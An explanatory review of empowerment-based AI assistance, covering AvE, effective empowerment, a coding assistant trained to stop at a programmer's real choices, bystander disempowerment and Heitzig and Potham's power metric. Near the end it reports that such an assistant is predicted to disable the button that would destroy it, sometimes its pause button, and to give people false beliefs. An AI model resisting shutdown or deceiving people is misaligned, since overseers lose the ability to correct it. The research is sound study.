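An assistant may have to help someone without knowing what they want. It could infer the goal from the person's behaviour, but if it guesses wrong it may get in the way. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the assistant should instead increase the person's empowerment, so that they can reach more places whatever their goal is. In the paper's example, a robot controls four doors. Opening doors B and C gives the person two new destinations. Opening A or D adds nothing, because the person can't fit through A, and D leads to the same place as C.

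### Control for someone else

The person's empowerment is the capacity of the channel from their actions to later states, given the assistant's policy:

𝓔ₕ(s | πᵣ) = max I(Aₕ; S′ | s, πᵣ), over all distributions of the person's action sequences

Here h is the human, r is the assistant (the "robot") and πᵣ is its policy. The assistant's behaviour is part of the channel, because the result of the person's action also depends on what the assistant does:

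p(s′ | s, aₕ) = Σ πᵣ(aᵣ | s) p(s′ | s, aₕ, aᵣ)

The sum runs over the assistant's actions.

Suppose a person is in E in the five-cell world, behind a locked door. All five actions leave the person in E, so their empowerment is 0 bits. The assistant can increase it without knowing where the person wants to go. If the assistant keeps the door open, the person can stay or go to C, so their one-step empowerment is 1 bit. Over two steps they can reach any of the five cells, so their two-step empowerment is 2.32 bits.

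Now suppose the person is in C and only the door to N is open, so their empowerment is 1 bit. A lever opens the doors to E, S and W but closes the one to N. Pulling it gives the person four possible cells, or 2 bits, so an assistant that maximises empowerment pulls the lever even if the person wants to go to N. If all five cells were equally likely goals, this would be a sensible gamble, since the chance that the person can reach their goal rises from 2/5 to 4/5. But the assistant would pull the lever even while the person was walking towards N, because the formula for empowerment doesn't include evidence about the goal.

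### Blocks, landers and kitchens

Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a simulated person in the centre of a grid, with heavy blocks on all four sides. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. They compared it with assistants that inferred the goal from the person's movements, over 100 trials with random goals:

| Assistant | Success rate | Average steps in successful trials |
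|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clue. An assistant that increased the person's empowerment avoided this failure, but the person took almost twice as long to reach the goal as with an assistant that had a short, correct list of possible goals.

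Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with help from a program that could override their controls. Calculating empowerment was too slow, so they gave the program a bonus for the variance of the craft's final positions in ten random simulated flights. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this program and 17% with one trained without the bonus. The bonus made the craft steadier, but with too large a bonus, the program kept the craft hovering and prevented any landing. Variance is also a crude substitute for control, since random disturbances increase it.

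*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) extends the approach to larger environments by using effective empowerment, the information the person's actual choices carry about later states. It proves that the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the person's average reward, if the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, every state is reachable and the assistant looks far enough ahead. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees some reward on average across those goals, but not for a particular person's goal.

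The method was tested in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a program that imitated human players in place of a person. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91.3 with an assistant using the method, 69.3 with one that acted at random and 39.2 with one that inferred the reward. Because the reward-inferring assistant did worse than the random one, this result is weak evidence against reward inference done well. In the other two kitchens, the method's assistant beat the random one 72.0 to 59.4 and 8.4 to 6.0.

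### Leaving the decisions to a programmer

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. They wanted this assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice. To train it, they cut an existing program at a random point and used a language model to estimate how likely the following text was. The assistant learned to produce the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.4. The first three have a combined probability of 0.92 and all four have 0.37, so the assistant stops after the third.

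The method relates to empowerment because a person's next piece of text can't carry more information about the future than its entropy. Predictable text has low entropy, so the person gives up little influence by letting the assistant write it. However, the method treats all unpredictable choices alike, so the assistant can stop writing at an arbitrary variable name just as it can at a choice of algorithm.

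In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to the same model without the training, which was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. They accepted 8.08% of the trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions (208 per person, compared with 333) that were about half as long, so some of the preference may come from fewer interruptions rather than better stopping points. Tests with a simulated programmer suggest that shorter suggestions aren't the whole explanation. For two of the three assistant models, limiting the untrained version to 10 tokens gave an acceptance rate similar to the trained version's, but the simulated programmer solved fewer problems. All the tests used competition problems, which differ from everyday programming.

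### When helping one person hinders another

An assistant that empowers one person can take control away from somebody else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in 5-by-5 grids with a user, a bystander, an assistant and movable boxes. They measured how much a person's next action revealed about that person's position three steps later. The assistant disempowered the bystander if the bystander's total over a run, with later steps discounted, was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each kind of assistant:

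| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Inferring the goal was no safer for the bystander, and it was much worse when the assistant could freeze people. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random, so the assistant using it had less reason to stop them.

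Some of the harm was a failure to help. In one layout the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it wouldn't help the user. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box. The percentages also depend on how the researchers generated the layouts, so they don't predict how often real assistants would cause such harm.

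One remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of the 110 layouts tested, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user earned less reward.

### Counting the goals within a person's reach

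Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace channel capacity with a measure of which goals a person could attain. They list possible goals, each a set of states, and assume a model of how the person would act if they had each goal. The person's capability for goal g, written C(s, g), is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it is γ times the expected capability at the next step, which makes it the discounted probability that the person will attain the goal. Individual power combines the capabilities:

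I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, and the preferred value is 2. With ζ = 2, being certain to get whichever of two things one wants is worth log₂(2 × 1²) = 1 bit, while a 50% chance of getting whichever of four things one wants is worth log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

In the five-cell world, suppose that each possible goal is to be in a particular cell, and that γ = 0.9. A person locked in E can attain only the goal of being there, so they have 0 bits of power. If the door is open, the sum over the five goals is 1 + 0.81 + 3 × 0.656 = 3.78, and the person has log₂ 3.78 = 1.92 bits of power. This measure resembles Turner and colleagues' measure of power, which also averages over goals, but it uses a model of how the person behaves instead of an optimal policy.

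That model can include mistakes. Suppose a person is 11 times as likely to pick the option they want as each other option. From a menu of 10, they choose correctly 55% of the time, which gives log₂(10 × 0.55²) = 1.60 bits without discounting. From a menu of 100, they choose correctly 10% of the time, which gives 0 bits. The channel capacity would rise from 3.32 to 6.64 bits, because it is calculated as if the person could use every option perfectly.

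To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI(s)), summed over people

where a larger ξ (xi) gives more protection to those with little power. Suppose the assistant can give two people 1 bit each, or give one 2.32 bits and the other none. The second option has the larger sum, but with ξ at 1 it gives P = −0.26 against 0 for the equal split, so the assistant chooses equality. If ξ is 2, no gain to three other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for taking someone's last bit. The long-term objective then combines P over future times. It gives extra weight to periods of low power, and it counts uncertainty about people's future power against an option. The assistant usually picks actions that score well but doesn't always take the best one, because the measure or the model may be wrong.

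Heitzig and Potham argue that several safety properties follow. In one model, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the assistant asks for confirmation once before it acts. In another, the assistant commits in advance to certain responses, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. Heitzig and Potham also expect the assistant to follow social norms and share resources fairly, though they offer no formal proof.

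The models also predict less welcome behaviour. For most settings, the assistant leaves its pause button working but disables the button that would destroy it, since destruction would permanently end its help. It also disables the pause button if it expects people to press it often or if they depend heavily on its help. It might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper on the approach, lists similar side effects, includes a grid-world experiment and calls for tests with real people.

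### Influence, revealed goals and attainment

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare three measures of a person's position:

- Empowerment, 𝓔(s), is the influence the person could have. In this version the person can react to what happens, and the whole trajectory counts.
- Goal revelation, I(G; ξ | s), is how much an observer would learn about the person's goal G from the trajectory ξ.
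- Individual power, I(s), is Heitzig and Potham's measure of how well the person could attain the possible goals.

They prove that

B(s) ≤ I(G; ξ | s) ≤ 𝓔(s)

where B(s) is a lower limit that rises with individual power. For N equally likely goals, no two of which the same trajectory can satisfy,

B(s) = log₂ N − H(e) − e log₂(N − 1), with e = 1 − 2^I(s)/N

Here H(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If e is above (N − 1)/N, B(s) is 0.

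The proof of the lower limit uses an observer who guesses that the person wanted whichever goal the trajectory satisfied. This guess is wrong with probability at most e, so Fano's inequality, a standard result, limits how much uncertainty about the goal can remain. The upper limit holds because the goal affects the trajectory only through the person's actions. The trajectory therefore can't reveal more about the goal than those actions can transmit.

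Neither inequality holds in reverse. Suppose a person has four possible goals and three steps, and the assistant can offer one of two interfaces. The first has seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The second lets the person go straight to any of the goals, but it has 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment offers the switches, so the person can't reach any of the goals.

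A trajectory can also reveal a person's goal without the person attaining it. Suppose a person has two possible goals and attains the one they pursue 90% of the time, while failures reveal nothing. The trajectory reveals 0.9 bits about the goal. If someone swaps the controls and the person doesn't adapt, each attempt leads to the other goal 90% of the time. An observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. A person who noticed the swap could use the controls in reverse.

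The three measures disagreed even in 1,000 random environments without useless switches or swapped controls. In 57.8% of them, the state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that maximising any of the three measures is safe.

They also derive a lower limit on goal revelation that an operator could estimate from records of a system in use:

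p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here p is how often people attain the goal they pursue, and q is the average share of all possible goals that a trajectory satisfies. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.25, people's behaviour reveals at least 1.37 bits about their goals. The operator also has to check that p is above q, because the formula also gives a positive number when people fail more often than they would by chance. The measurement is recommended for monitoring but not for training, since a system rewarded on it could corrupt it.

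### Learning the goal instead

The main alternative is to learn a reward function from the person's behaviour. In an assistance game, the person and the assistant share a reward that only the person knows, and the assistant updates its beliefs about that reward as the person acts. The inferred reward can be a faulty proxy if the true goal is not among those the assistant considers, if people's actions don't reflect what they want, or if their wants change. Learning from people's approval carries a related risk. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that optimising for short-term satisfaction may encourage behaviour that undermines people's long-term empowerment.

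An assistant that learns the goal can, however, help people who want fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child, which limits where they can go on holiday. An assistant that maximised their empowerment might try to stop them having the child. Someone also has to decide whom to empower. The same method, with the sign of its objective reversed, would take control away from people.

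Empowering people still requires modeling them. The coding assistant relies on predictions of what a programmer will write, and Heitzig and Potham's objective needs a list of goals and a model of how people pursue each one. Both methods avoid only having to guess which goal a person has now.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the assistant gives more weight to the goals it thinks more likely. In the lever example, let w be the probability that the person wants N, with the rest split equally among the other four cells. Leaving the lever alone keeps the wanted cell within reach with probability w + (1 − w)/4, and pulling it does so with probability 1 − w. The assistant should therefore leave the door to N open when w is above 3/7, or about 43%. But a mistaken belief can do harm. If the assistant were 60% sure that the person wanted N, but the person actually wanted E, it would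 leave the door to E closed, whereas an assistant that ignored the evidence would have opened it.
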